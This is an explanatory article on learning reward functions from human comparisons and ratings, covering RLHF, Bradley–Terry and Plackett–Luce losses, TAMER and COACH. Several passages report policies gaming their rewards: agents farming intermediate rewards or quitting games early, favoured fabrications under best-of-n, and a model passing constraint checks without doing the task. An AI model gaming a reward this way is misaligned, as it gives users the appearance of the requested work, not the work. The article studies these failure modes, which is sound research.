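# Learning reward functions from human ratings and preferences: methods and failure modes

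## Why reward functions are learned from human judgements

Reward learning is a group of methods for training AI systems on tasks whose goal people can recognise but cannot write down. Reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system improves by trial and error, needs a reward function, a rule that gives higher numbers to better behaviour. In chess, the rule can be as simple as 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. Nobody has such a rule for a helpful answer or a well-scrambled egg, so reward learning fits one to human judgements. People look at examples of behaviour and either rate each one, say from 1 to 5, or compare two and pick the better. A neural network called the reward model learns to predict these judgements, and its predictions serve as the reward in training. The best-known version is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which AI companies use to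 train chatbots.

### Easy to recognise, hard to specify

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, trained a simulated hopping robot to do a backflip. It is unclear how to write a formula for a backflip in terms of the positions and speeds of the robot's parts, but anyone who watches two short clips can see which looks more like a backflip. After 900 such comparisons, which took less than an hour, the robot could repeatedly flip and land upright.

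The same problem arises in summarizing text. Researchers had long scored summaries automatically with ROUGE, which measures how many words and phrases a summary shares with one that a person wrote. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) compared ROUGE with human labellers' choices between summaries of Reddit posts. ROUGE agreed with the labellers about 57% of the time on summaries from models that had only imitated human examples. On the better summaries from a model trained with human feedback, agreement fell to about 50%, no better than chance.

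A hand-written reward can also produce unintended behaviour when a system optimises it hard. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) mentions agents that scored well by collecting intermediate rewards without ever reaching the goal, and others that did so by leaving a game early to avoid losing points.

The obvious alternative to learning from judgements is learning from demonstrations, either by copying them directly or by inferring a reward function from them (inverse reinforcement learning). But people cannot easily demonstrate how to move a non-human body with many joints. Kaufmann and colleagues point out that even where demonstrations exist, they generally do not determine a single reward function, the learner struggles to outperform the demonstrator, and people often do not behave as they would want a machine to behave. Stiennon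 and colleagues also note that when a model learns by copying text, the training objective does not distinguish important errors, such as invented facts, from unimportant ones, such as a different choice of synonym.

People can tell a good answer from a bad one far more easily than they can write a good one. Lambert's online textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives this as a core intuition for why preference data works so well. The advantage is smaller where people cannot easily evaluate the result, and Stiennon and colleagues had already named such tasks as a hard case for later work.

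People can't reward an agent directly throughout its training because reinforcement learning may need hundreds or thousands of hours of experience, which is too much for anyone to watch. In experiments by Christiano and colleagues, people judged less than 1% of what the agent did, and a reward model trained on those judgements scored the rest.

### The three-step loop

The policy is the system that people want to improve. It might be a controller that turns a robot's sensor readings into movements, or a language model that summarizes Reddit posts. A language model's output for one prompt, such as a 40-word summary, is called a response. The counterpart in robotics is a trajectory segment, a short run of observations and actions, such as a one- or two-second clip of a hopping robot in mid-air.

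The loop begins with human judgements. Stiennon and colleagues drew several summaries of each post, some from the current policy and some from earlier models or human writers, and sent them in pairs to labellers, who chose the better summary in each pair. They released 64,832 comparisons. Labellers agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, and the researchers agreed with one another 73% of the time, so even careful people disagree on about a quarter of pairs.

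To fit the reward model, the team took a language model that could already summarise, added an output layer that produces a single number, and trained the whole network to score the summary the labeller chose above the one they rejected. To test whether a reward model generalises, researchers keep some comparisons out of training and measure its held-out accuracy, which is the share of those comparisons in which it gives the chosen response the higher score. Disagreement between labellers limits this accuracy. On news articles, a type of text absent from its training comparisons, the team's larger reward model agreed with labellers 66.5% of the time, while labellers agreed with each other 66.9% of the time.

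The third step is to optimise the policy against the reward model. In reinforcement learning, the policy writes a response, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm changes the policy's parameters slightly so that responses which scored better than expected become more likely. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, repeated this for two million responses per run. They also charged the policy for moving away from its starting point, and Stiennon and colleagues did the same. The quantity that the policy maximises is

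R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log [π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)]

Here x is the prompt, y is the response and r is the reward model's score. π(y|x) is the probability the policy now assigns to that response, π₀(y|x) is the probability it assigned at the start, and β sets the size of the penalty. A response that has become 100 times more likely loses about 4.6β points.

The average of the logarithm in this formula over the policy's own responses is the KL divergence, which measures how far the policy has moved. Suppose the policy opens half its summaries with "I" and half with "My" before training, and all of them with "I" afterwards, with no other change. The KL divergence is then log 2, or about 0.69 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). If the policy has not changed, the divergence is zero. Stiennon and colleagues use the penalty to stop the policy from settling on one kind of response too soon and to keep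 its responses close to those the reward model was trained on.

Best-of-n does the third step without further training. The policy draws n responses to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the user sees only the highest-scoring one. Because the policy doesn't change, this is a simple way to test a reward function, though each answer takes n times as much computation to generate. Stiennon and colleagues used it to compare their reward models with ROUGE. Summary quality peaked sooner, and at a substantially lower level, under ROUGE than under their reward models.

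Developers usually repeat the training loop. *Deep Reinforcement Learning*, a 2026 textbook, treats RLHF as a continuing process in which teams keep updating the preference data, reward model, evaluation prompts and safety policies. Whether new judgements are worth collecting depends on the task. In the summarisation experiments of Ziegler and colleagues, 71% of the time labellers preferred a policy whose reward model kept receiving new judgements over one whose reward model was trained only on judgements of the original model's outputs. For simple changes of style, the two approaches worked about equally well.

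### Why rare errors matter

A reward model is tested on how well it predicts which of two responses a person would choose, but it is then used as a target for optimisation, and the policy searches for the responses that score highest. Average error is a reasonable guide to how well the model predicts choices. It can be badly misleading about how well the model works as a target, because a search for high scores also finds responses that the model scores too high.

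A flaw that barely lowers a reward model's held-out accuracy can still affect most of the responses it selects. For example, a reward model might rank responses correctly except for fluent fabrications, which it gives the top score. If the policy produces one fabrication in every 1,000 responses, about one in 500 random pairs contains one, so the flaw lowers held-out accuracy by at most 0.2 percentage points, and an evaluator would probably not notice. Under best-of-10 sampling, the user sees a fabrication about 1% of the time. Under best-of-1,000, this rises to 63%, the chance that at least one of the thousand responses is a fabrication.

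Reinforcement learning can have the same effect. The policy that maximises the formula above multiplies each response's starting probability by e^(r/β), then rescales the results so they sum to 1. If fabrications score 7β higher than everything else, their odds rise by a factor of about 1,100. Fabrications that started as one in a thousand responses would then make up roughly half of the policy's output.

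Optimisation also changes which behaviour the reward model has to score. The training distribution is the range and frequency of the behaviour people judged. The policy-induced distribution is the range and frequency of the policy's behaviour after optimisation. In the game Pong, Christiano and colleagues tried collecting every comparison at the beginning of training, so the training distribution was a beginner's clumsy play. The agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win any, and the policy-induced distribution came to include extremely long volleys that repeated the same sequence of shots, which none of the comparisons had covered.

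Held-out accuracy is normally measured on the training distribution, so high accuracy is only weak evidence about the behaviour that optimisation will produce. Researchers therefore distinguish the true reward, which is what people actually want, from the proxy reward, which is the learned stand-in. The two can rise together at first and then diverge. For example, Stiennon and colleagues found that light optimisation improved summaries but heavier optimisation made them worse.

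### From shaping to language models

Learning rewards from human judgements is older than chatbots. In 2009, a method called TAMER let a person shape an agent's behaviour by giving it feedback as it acted. According to Kaufmann and colleagues, two research groups independently introduced preference-based reinforcement learning in 2011, which replaced numerical rewards with qualitative judgements such as which of two behaviours is better. Stiennon and colleagues trace their reward-modelling approach to learning to rank, a neighbouring field that had already been fitting scores to people's choices among search results. The early preference-based systems were small, and some handled movement with four degrees of freedom and assumed that the reward was a weighted sum of hand-coded features.

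In 2017 Christiano and colleagues, at OpenAI and DeepMind, applied deep neural networks to the problem, which let them train robots with dozens of degrees of freedom and agents that played Atari games. Ziegler and colleagues applied the method to pretrained language models in 2019, and the work on Reddit summaries followed a year later. InstructGPT, in 2022, was trained in the order that *Deep Reinforcement Learning* treats as standard: imitating good responses, fitting a reward model, then optimising against it. People preferred its answers to those of much larger models without such training. The name RLHF came into use around this time.

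### Where learned rewards remain in 2026

Much language model training now uses no reward model. Where a program can check the answer, by comparing it with a known solution or by running tests on code, developers use the check as the reward. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning for language models, recommends making a task checkable whenever possible. A program gives the same answer the same score every time, uses very little compute, and does not score flattery higher, whereas a policy can learn to exploit a learned scorer's errors. Open-ended helpfulness mostly cannot be checked this way.

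Rubrics can provide rewards for many tasks outside mathematics and code. A rubric is a written list of criteria. A language model acts as judge and marks a response on each criterion, and a program combines the marks into one number. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) notes that this reward depends heavily on the quality of the judge. Reward models trained on preferences apply just as broadly, but *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) notes that they need preference data and that their scores can be opaque.

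Recent models mix these sources. Most of the reinforcement learning for NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) takes place in a stage with 21 training environments, including mathematics, code, safety and chat. NVIDIA also trained a reward model on human preferences, used it throughout that stage, and then ran a final stage of RLHF alone. In *Rufus-Air*, Chang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) at Amazon used the learned reward only in the last of eight stages, because a learned reward is especially easy to game and a late stage shortens the time the policy spends optimising it. The stage raised the model's win rate on a creative-writing test from 38.6% to 53.0%, though another language model judged the results. The team left out prompts with complex instructions because the reward model could not assess them reliably.

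Automatic checks can also be exploited, as the developer Reflection found with its Beam model. When a program checked only that a response obeyed a constraint, such as a length limit or a forbidden word, the policy learned to pass the check without doing what the user asked. Reflection's reward for these tasks therefore also requires a judge's approval. For conversation, the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a reward model that the team calibrated against human judgements, with new labels every two weeks on responses from the latest versions. Labellers cared most about covering the whole request in early versions, and gave more weight to staying focused as the model improved. In the first version of this training, quality peaked early and then collapsed as the policy exploited the reward model. Quality held up better in the final version. Human raters preferred Beam to a rival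 model, GLM-5.2, 56.3% of the time, and Reflection's automated judge had predicted 56.5%.

DeepSeek has moved furthest from the older design. For tasks that are hard to check, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) drops the conventional reward model that outputs only a number. Instead, the policy network acts as the judge, guided by rubrics, and is trained to judge alongside its other tasks. DeepSeek reports that this needs only a small, diverse set of human annotations. It is hard to tell how common such limited use of human annotations is among other developers because, as Lambert notes, the balance between human and AI-generated preference data in the latest models is not public.

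## Fitting a reward to comparisons and rankings

A labeller who picks the better of two summaries gives the developer one bit of information, but a reward model has to assign every summary a number. Developers usually convert comparisons into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, a formula that gives the probability that one item beats another from their scores. Ernst Zermelo studied it in the 1920s as a way to score tournaments, and it is named after Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, who presented it in 1952. Chess players' Elo ratings use the same formula on a different scale.

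### From choices to a loss function

Suppose a reward function r scores two responses to the same prompt, A and B. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the probability that a person chooses A is

P(A over B) = e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B)) = σ(r(A) − r(B))

Here σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) is the sigmoid function, which turns any number into a probability. The predicted probability depends only on the gap between the two rewards. With a gap of 0, the formula predicts that people choose A 50% of the time. A gap of 1 gives 73%, and a gap of 2 gives 88%.

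*Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) explains what this formula assumes about people. It assumes that each response has a fixed true value, and that each labeller misjudges that value by some amount and picks whichever response seems better. If the errors are independent and follow a Gumbel distribution (a lopsided bell curve) with the same spread for every response, the probability of choosing A over B is exactly the sigmoid of A's true value minus B's. If the errors follow a normal distribution instead, the result is a model that Louis Thurstone proposed in 1927, which makes similar predictions.

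Fitting a reward model runs the formula backwards. The developer already has people's choices and looks for rewards that make those choices likely. For each comparison, the loss is

loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

This is the cross-entropy loss, which engineers also use to train ordinary classifiers. Training lowers it by gradient descent, which repeatedly nudges the network's parameters in the direction that reduces the loss fastest. For one comparison, that direction is

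[1 − σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected))] × [∇r(chosen) − ∇r(rejected)]

where ∇r is the change in parameters that raises a response's reward fastest. The second bracket raises the reward of the chosen response and lowers that of the rejected one. The first bracket sets the strength of the nudge. It equals the probability that the formula gave to the choice the person did not make, so it shrinks as the gap grows.

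| Chosen reward minus rejected reward | Predicted chance of this choice | Loss | Strength of the nudge |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 12% | 2.13 | 0.88 |
| 0 | 50% | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.31 | 0.27 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.13 | 0.12 |
| 4 | 98% | 0.02 | 0.02 |

The nudge never quite reaches zero. If everyone who sees a pair chooses A, widening the gap always lowers the loss, so the gap can grow without limit. Disagreement limits it. If 73 people in 100 choose A, their nudges balance those of the other 27 at a gap of about 1. But most datasets contain only one judgement of each pair, so developers need another way to limit the gap. Lambert describes the most common one, which is to go through the data only once.

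Sun and colleagues contrast reward modelling with a chatbot leaderboard built from 1.7 million comparisons among 130 language models. Each model appeared in more than 26,000 comparisons on average, enough to estimate a separate score for each one. Preference datasets are typically much sparser, with each response compared only once, and the reward model must also score responses that nobody has judged. It can do so only because one network scores every response, so a judgement about one summary also shifts the scores of similar summaries. Sun and colleagues prove that such a network recovers the true reward gaps as comparisons accumulate, provided that people choose according to the formula and that the reward varies smoothly with a fixed numerical representation of the text. Pairs of similar quality are the most informative about the size of a gap, because agreement barely changes once the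 gap is large. Gaps of 5 and 6, for example, correspond to 99.3% and 99.8% agreement, a difference too small to detect in most datasets.

### What a ranking adds

The Plackett–Luce model extends the formula from pairs to rankings. It treats a ranking as a series of choices: the person picks the best response from the whole set, then the best of those that remain, and so on. For K responses in the order y₁, y₂, …, y_K, the probability is the product, over every position i, of

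e^r(yᵢ) / (e^r(yᵢ) + e^r(yᵢ₊₁) + … + e^r(y_K))

Under the Plackett–Luce model, if three responses have rewards 2, 1 and 0, the probability that the best one ranks first is e²/(e² + e¹ + e⁰), or about 0.67. The probability that the middle one then ranks above the worst is e¹/(e¹ + e⁰), or about 0.73. The correct full order therefore has a probability of 0.67 × 0.73, or about 0.49, while the exact reverse has a probability of about 0.02. With only two responses, the model reduces to Bradley–Terry.

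*Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences* (Palan, Landolfi and colleagues, 2019) compares learning from full rankings with learning from choices of the single best option. The experiment used two simulated tasks, driving down a highway and landing a spacecraft. The true reward was a weighted sum of features such as speed and distance from other vehicles, and the learner had 25 queries to estimate the weights. Its estimates were more accurate when each answer ranked all the options than when each answer named only the best. Ranking three options worked as well as choosing the best of five, which is plausible because three options have six possible orders, while a choice among five has only five outcomes. However, the answers were simulated, and the experiment counted queries rather than effort. People may take longer to rank options than to choose one,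 or make more mistakes in the lower places.

Language model developers often collect rankings and then break them into pairs. For InstructGPT, labellers ranked 4 to 9 responses to each prompt, which gives 6 to 36 pairs. Pairs from one ranking overlap heavily, and Lambert explains that a reward model overfits if developers shuffle them into the dataset as unrelated examples. The InstructGPT team kept all the pairs from a prompt in one training batch and averaged their losses, so that a prompt with 9 responses counted no more than a prompt with 4. The developers of the Starling chatbots instead trained on whole rankings, using a Plackett–Luce loss.

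### Ties and strength of preference

Labellers sometimes see no difference between two responses. The simplest remedy is to count a tie as half a win for each response, which pulls their rewards closer together. *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model* notes that counting ties this way breaks the model's statistical assumptions but can work well if the aim is only to estimate how strong each item is.

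Two older extensions give ties their own probability, and *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (2024) compares them. In the Rao–Kupper version, A has to clear a threshold α to win, so its chance of winning is σ(gap − α). In Davidson's version, the chance of a tie is ν/(ν + e^(gap/2) + e^(−gap/2)), where ν sets how readily people declare one. With ν at 1, that chance is one third when the gap is 0 and 12% when the gap is 4. *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties* (2024) applies a model of this kind to reward learning and corrects a bias in the estimated strength of preferences. The paper had no human-labelled dataset with ties to test on, because collecting one is expensive.

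Labellers can also say how much better the preferred response is. Meta asked for this when training its Llama 2 chatbots, on a scale from "negligibly better" to "significantly better", and changed the loss to −log σ(gap − m). The margin m could be 3 for the strongest preferences and 0 for the weakest. With a margin of 3, a pair whose gap is already 3 still has a gradient of magnitude 0.5 with respect to the gap, the same as a pair with equal rewards and no margin. *Llama 2* (2023) reports that margins made the reward model more accurate on clearly different pairs, but large ones made it less accurate on similar pairs and pushed scores towards two extremes. According to Lambert, Meta dropped the margin for Llama 3 because the benefit had shrunk, and most developers now ignore the strength of preferences.

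Other teams multiply the loss by a larger weight for stronger preferences, or treat "significantly better" as a 95% chance of being chosen and "negligibly better" as 65%. Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026) object in *Beyond Binary Preferences* that people pick all these numbers by hand, with no theory of how people grade. Their method learns cut-off points along with the reward. The grade depends on which cut-offs a noisy version of the reward gap falls between, with a middle band for "about equal". They tested it on three language models, two datasets and two benchmarks. By their tables, their best version beat all three hand-set methods in seven of the twelve combinations, a modest advantage. It was clearly better at predicting the grades themselves, coming within one grade on 72.5% of unseen pairs, against 48.7% for the best alternative.

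### The 2017 algorithm, step by step

Christiano and colleagues fitted rewards to clips of movement instead of text. This raises a different problem, because a person judges a whole clip but reinforcement learning works best with a reward at every moment.

Their algorithm starts with an agent that acts at random. After reading a one- or two-sentence description of the task, a contractor watches two clips of the agent, each one to two seconds long. The contractor picks the better clip, calls them equally good, or says they can't be compared. Most answers take three to five seconds. The algorithm counts a tie as half a choice for each clip and discards pairs the contractor couldn't compare.

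The reward model assigns a number to every time step and adds these up over each clip. The difference between the two clips' sums then goes into the Bradley–Terry formula. Each preference applies to a whole clip, so the network has to infer which moments mattered from many overlapping examples. Weighting all steps equally assumes that people don't care when in the clip something good happens, and later researchers have questioned whether people judge summed reward at all. Clips still worked much better than single frames, which would have required many more comparisons for the same result. Longer clips provided more information per clip but less per frame, and people needed some time to understand even a very short clip. The team chose the shortest length at which this initial time no longer made up most of the time spent on a comparison.

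The team also assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time, because a tired contractor can press the wrong key even when the answer is obvious. The predicted probability becomes 0.9 × σ(gap) + 0.05, which never exceeds 95%. This reduces the effect of a mistaken answer on the network. If the network scores the chosen clip 6 points below the rejected one, the nudge has a strength of nearly 1 under the plain formula, the maximum for any comparison. With the 10% allowance, it falls to about 0.04.

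The reward is the average of several networks, three by default, each trained on its own random resample of the comparisons. About 37% of each network's data is held out and used to adjust a penalty on large parameters, which guards against overfitting. The algorithm sends people the pairs of clips on which the networks disagree most. The agent trains on the average reward and produces new clips while people compare clips and the networks train.

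The team first tested the method on tasks with a known reward, which they hid from the agent and used to measure success. On eight simulated robotics tasks, agents trained with 700 human comparisons did nearly as well as agents trained on the true reward with ordinary reinforcement learning. With 1,400 comparisons from a program that always preferred the clip with more true reward, agents did slightly better than those trained on the true reward. The team suggests that the learned reward offers more guidance because it is higher for behaviour that usually leads to success. Human comparisons ranged from half as useful as the program's to equally useful, except on a four-legged robot called Ant, where they were more useful. The instructions had told people to prefer a robot that was standing upright, which turned out to help.

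Agents trained on 5,500 human comparisons per Atari game learned a good deal in most of the seven games but often fell short of ordinary reinforcement learning. In Qbert, the agent never got past the first level, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing. In the racing game Enduro, an agent trained on the game's own score seldom overtook another car by chance. People rewarded any progress towards overtaking, and the agent trained on their comparisons did better.

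The team answered the queries for new behaviours themselves, making 900 comparisons for the backflip, 800 for running on one leg and about 1,300 for driving level with other cars in Enduro. The human results on the standard tasks are weaker evidence than the headline figures suggest, because each robotics curve comes from a single training run and one of the researchers supplied the answers for two of the tasks. The comparisons cost little to collect. The team estimated that the five hours of labour for 5,000 comparisons would cost about $36 at the US minimum wage, close to the $25 spent on computing.

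### What comparisons cannot determine

Comparisons between responses to the same prompt don't show how responses to different prompts compare. Suppose a reward model gives two answers to a cooking question scores of 3 and 2, and two answers to a legal question scores of 1 and 0. Adding 10 to both legal scores leaves both gaps at 1. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) states the general result that adding any constant to all the scores for a prompt leaves every predicted preference unchanged. The network still outputs a definite score for each answer, but how scores for different prompts compare depends on how the network happens to generalise and has not been checked against any human judgement.

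Adding a different constant to the scores for each prompt does no harm when the optimiser only chooses among responses to the same prompt. Best-of-n still picks the same response, and reinforcement learning with a KL penalty still has the same optimal policy. The constants can cause errors when a developer compares scores across prompts, for example by discarding every training example that scores below 2. That rule may remove good legal answers and keep poor recipes.

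People could settle the matter by comparing answers to different prompts. Sun and colleagues tried this with labels from a gold reward model, a large model that stands in for the human so that researchers know the true reward. Comparing across prompts produced better reward models, and it helped most when the responses to each prompt were similar in quality. Random pairs from different prompts tend to differ more in quality, so a noisy labeller gets more of them right. The gold model could label these pairs easily, but a person might well struggle to say whether a recipe is better than a piece of legal advice.

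In robotics, the same ambiguity applies to each time step. Adding 1 to the reward at every step does not affect a comparison between two clips of equal length. But if an episode can end early, adding 1 per step gives the agent a reason to prolong it, and subtracting 1 gives the agent a reason to end it. Christiano and colleagues normalized the learned reward to average zero. They had also removed early endings from their tasks because an ending can reveal the goal.

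The scale of the reward is also arbitrary. If the true rewards and people's errors in judging them were all ten times as large, people would make the same choices with the same frequency, so no number of comparisons could distinguish the two cases. The Bradley–Terry formula sets the scale by assuming a fixed spread for these errors.

A reward gap therefore measures how consistently people choose one answer over another, which may differ from how much the choice matters. If 99% of labellers prefer an answer without a spelling mistake to the same answer with one, the fitted gap is 4.6. If 73% prefer the answer with safer medical advice, the gap is 1. A policy trained on these scores gains more reward from correct spelling than from safer advice.

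Arbitrary units also make two reward models hard to compare. Afsharrad and colleagues report that when their model ranked a pair wrongly, the average gap in reward was 0.50, compared with 3.83 for a standard Bradley–Terry model. Part of this improvement may be a change of units, because their training penalises large cut-off points, which can shrink the whole reward scale.

Comparisons also cannot separate quality from a consistent bias. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) considers labellers who do not pay full attention to what they read and fall back on defaults, such as preferring concise answers or familiar formats. If the default can be expressed as a score for each answer, a Bradley–Terry model can fit the labellers' choices perfectly with a reward equal to quality plus bias, so a good fit is not evidence that the bias is absent.

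### Intransitive preferences

Giving each response one number also assumes that preferences are transitive: if people prefer A to B and B to C, they prefer A to C. The Bradley–Terry model also constrains how strong these preferences can be. If 73% prefer A to B and 73% prefer B to C, then 88% must prefer A to C. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* shows that the model holds exactly when the log-odds of preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A sum to zero, and the same is true for every other loop of comparisons. The rewards are then unique apart from an added constant.

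Pooling can break this condition even if every labeller is consistent. Suppose three people rank responses A, B and C in the orders A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A, so the majority preferences form a Condorcet cycle. The best Bradley–Terry fit gives all three responses the same reward and predicts an even split on every pair, although each pair splits two to one. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) offers the same explanation for cycles in the choices of language models, which may switch between several orderings that are each consistent.

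*Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) proves that a reward model can represent people's preferences if and only if those preferences contain no Condorcet cycle. It also shows that, under mild assumptions, the probability of at least one cycle approaches 1 exponentially fast as the number of responses grows. This rules out a perfect reward model for a large set of responses. But the result does not show that cycles are common, and a single cycle among mediocre responses would have little effect on a policy that never produces those responses.

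*LFQA-HP-1M* (2026) tested language models as judges of long answers and found cycles in 4.7% of cases for GPT-4o, 12.2% for Llama-4 and 15.3% for Gemini-2.5. But noise alone produces cycles. A judge who followed the Bradley–Terry formula exactly, with rewards of 2, 1 and 0, would give cyclic answers about 13% of the time if each pair came up once. With three equally good responses, the figure would be 25%. To find real intransitivity, researchers must have a judge compare the same pairs repeatedly and check whether the majorities form a cycle. The rates for these three models are also weak evidence about human labellers.

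Some reward models can represent cycles. The most direct kind takes two responses at once and predicts which one people prefer, but the number of predictions needed to rank K responses grows with K². For best-of-1,000, that means comparing about half a million pairs, whereas a model that scores each response separately computes only 1,000 scores. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) describes a design that needs less computation, the general preference model, which gives each response a short list of numbers. A fixed formula combines two lists into a preference that changes sign when the responses swap places, and the computation grows only in proportion to K. With either design, a cycle still has no best response to pick, because every response in it loses to another.

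### Whether the right order is enough

Sun and colleagues defend reward models on different grounds. To choose the best of several responses, a developer needs only their order. Transforming the rewards in a way that preserves this order, such as doubling or cubing them, doesn't change the choice. The predicted probabilities can therefore be wrong as long as better responses score higher. Sun and colleagues also prove that a reward model that agrees closely enough with noisy labels will mostly agree with the true order, provided people are more reliable when the true gap between responses is larger. Bradley–Terry meets this requirement, as do many other models.

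One alternative to Bradley–Terry is an ordinary classifier that predicts whether a labeller chose a response from that response alone. Its log-odds serve as the reward. Sun and colleagues compared the two methods in more than 12,000 runs, using gold reward models as labellers and best-of-500 to test the results. The classifier generally did better, but Bradley–Terry did better when fewer than 10% of the labels were wrong, a lower error rate than in most human data.

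These results support the argument, but in a setting that favours it. The simulated labellers' errors followed the Bradley–Terry formula exactly, so the experiments contain no cycles or shared biases. The experiments also used best-of-n optimisation, which depends only on how the reward function orders the candidates.

Reinforcement learning maximises average reward, so the best policy depends on the size of the gaps between rewards as well as their order. Suppose one policy always gives an adequate answer, while another gives an excellent answer half the time and a harmful one the other half. If excellent, adequate and harmful answers earn rewards of 2, 1 and 0, both policies have the same average. If the adequate answer earns 1.9 instead, the first policy has the higher average. If the adequate answer still earns 1 but the excellent answer earns 10, the second policy does, although the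 order of the three answers has not changed.

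## Fitting a reward to ratings and scores

A rating is a judgement of one piece of behaviour by itself, so it can record things that a comparison leaves out. A labeller who reads two bad summaries can give both 1 out of 5, whereas a comparison records only which is less bad. A rating is also a number, so a reward model can learn to predict it directly. But the number depends on who gives it and on what that person has seen before.

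### TAMER: learning from live approval

Knox and Stone (2009) introduced TAMER in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*. A person watches an agent act and presses one key to approve and another to disapprove. A reward model learns to predict this signal from the agent's situation and action, and the agent takes the action with the highest predicted approval. TAMER uses only the next signal, rather than adding up future rewards as ordinary reinforcement learning does, because an attentive trainer has already considered an action's long-term effects.

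The reward model in these experiments was a weighted sum of features. After each signal h, the system updates the weights:

new weights = old weights + step size × (h − predicted h) × features

This is linear regression, one example at a time. If the trainer presses nothing, the system makes no update, because the trainer may have stopped paying attention.

People react too slowly to judge every action in a fast task. In Mountain Car, a simulated car rocks back and forth to climb out of a valley, and the agent acts about every 0.15 seconds. TAMER therefore spreads each feedback signal over recent actions, in proportion to the chance that the trainer was responding to each one. For this task, Knox and Stone assumed a delay between 0.2 and 0.6 seconds, with every delay in that range equally likely. If the trainer presses a key just as an action ends, that action gets no credit because it began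 only 0.15 seconds earlier. The action before it gets 25%, and the two before that get 37.5% each.

Nine people trained agents to play Tetris, and by the third game the agents cleared 66 lines on average. The best automatic methods eventually cleared hundreds of thousands of lines per game, but they needed thousands of games and learned nothing in the first 500. *Deep TAMER* (2017) replaced the weighted sum with a neural network that could learn from screen pixels. In the Atari game Bowling, its agents outscored their trainers after seven minutes of training.

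### Trainers' standards change

TAMER's regression works best if the same action earns the same signal throughout training. Knox and Stone suspected that the signal would change, because trainers would expect more as the agent improved. MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues tested this in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2017) by having online workers train a virtual dog to reach a goal quickly without crossing a forbidden area.

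The researchers scripted the dog's behaviour. In the first two rounds, some workers saw it walk straight through the forbidden area, some saw it take a slow detour, and some saw it take the shortest safe route. In the third round, all workers saw it take the detour. Workers rated each step from −50 to 50. The median rating for the first step of that detour was +24 among workers who had seen the dog walk through the forbidden area, −23.5 among those who had already seen the detour twice, and −18 among those who had seen the shortest safe route.

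MacGlashan and colleagues concluded that people rate an action relative to what the learner usually does. Reinforcement learning already has a name for this quantity, the advantage:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

Q(s, a) is the total future reward the agent can expect after taking action a in situation s. V(s) is the average of Q(s, a) over the actions the agent currently tends to choose. As the agent chooses a good action more often, V rises towards that action's Q and the advantage, Q − V, shrinks to zero, much as a trainer stops praising a dog for a trick it has mastered.

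The team's algorithm, COACH, treats each signal as an estimate of the advantage and uses it to change the policy directly, making the action more likely after approval and less likely after disapproval. The team compared COACH with TAMER on a small wheeled robot. With TAMER, they rewarded the robot many times in quick succession for staying still near a pink ball, then trained it to drive forward when it saw only a cylinder. When both objects were in view, the robot correctly stayed still. The trainer rewarded it once, and it drove off. The single reward was smaller than the regression had predicted, so the update lowered the predicted approval for staying below that for driving.

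COACH learned all five behaviours the team tried, each in under two minutes, while TAMER learned three. This was more a demonstration than a fair comparison, because the trainer was one of the researchers and used training techniques that COACH was designed to support. COACH also has no reward function, so it learns only while someone is giving feedback, which makes long training runs impractical.

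### Loss functions for scores, categories and thumbs

For ratings of recorded behaviour, the simplest loss is the squared error between the reward and the rating s:

loss = (r(x, y) − s)²

For a clip of robot movement, r is again the sum over time steps. The loss is smallest when the reward equals the average rating, so if three people give a response 2, 5 and 5, the best prediction is 4. Unlike the Bradley–Terry loss, squared error gives the reward a fixed zero and unit. A recipe and a piece of legal advice that both score 4 are then equally good, if raters use the scale the same way for both. But squared error treats the step from 1 to 2 as equal to the step from 4 to 5, which raters may not intend.

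Losses for ordinal categories, such as "bad", "neutral" and "good", avoid that assumption to varying degrees. Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor (2026), in *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error*, describe an earlier method that divides the range of possible rewards, scaled from 0 to 1, into one band per category. If G is a clip's predicted total reward and band i runs from Bᵢ to Bᵢ₊₁, the probability of category i is proportional to

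e^(−k(G − Bᵢ)(G − Bᵢ₊₁))

The product of the two brackets is negative only inside the band, so the category is most likely there, and k sets how sharply its probability falls outside the band. With three equal bands, k at 10 and G at 0.5, "neutral" has a probability of 60% and the other two categories have 20% each. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability of the category the person chose.

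Kharyal and colleagues object that this loss pulls every clip in a category towards the middle of its band, even if some "good" clips are much better than others. Their alternative, R4, draws one clip from each category, ranks the clips by predicted reward, and penalises the squared difference between each clip's rank and its category. If the model ranks the good clip first but swaps the neutral and bad clips, the loss is (0² + 1² + 1²)/3, or about 0.67. In practice, R4 uses smoothed ranks because gradient descent needs a loss that changes gradually.

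R4 needs no fixed boundaries, so raters can split or merge categories as the agent improves and their standards shift. But only the order of the clips affects the loss, so the model does not learn whether a "good" clip is good in absolute terms, as is also true with comparisons.

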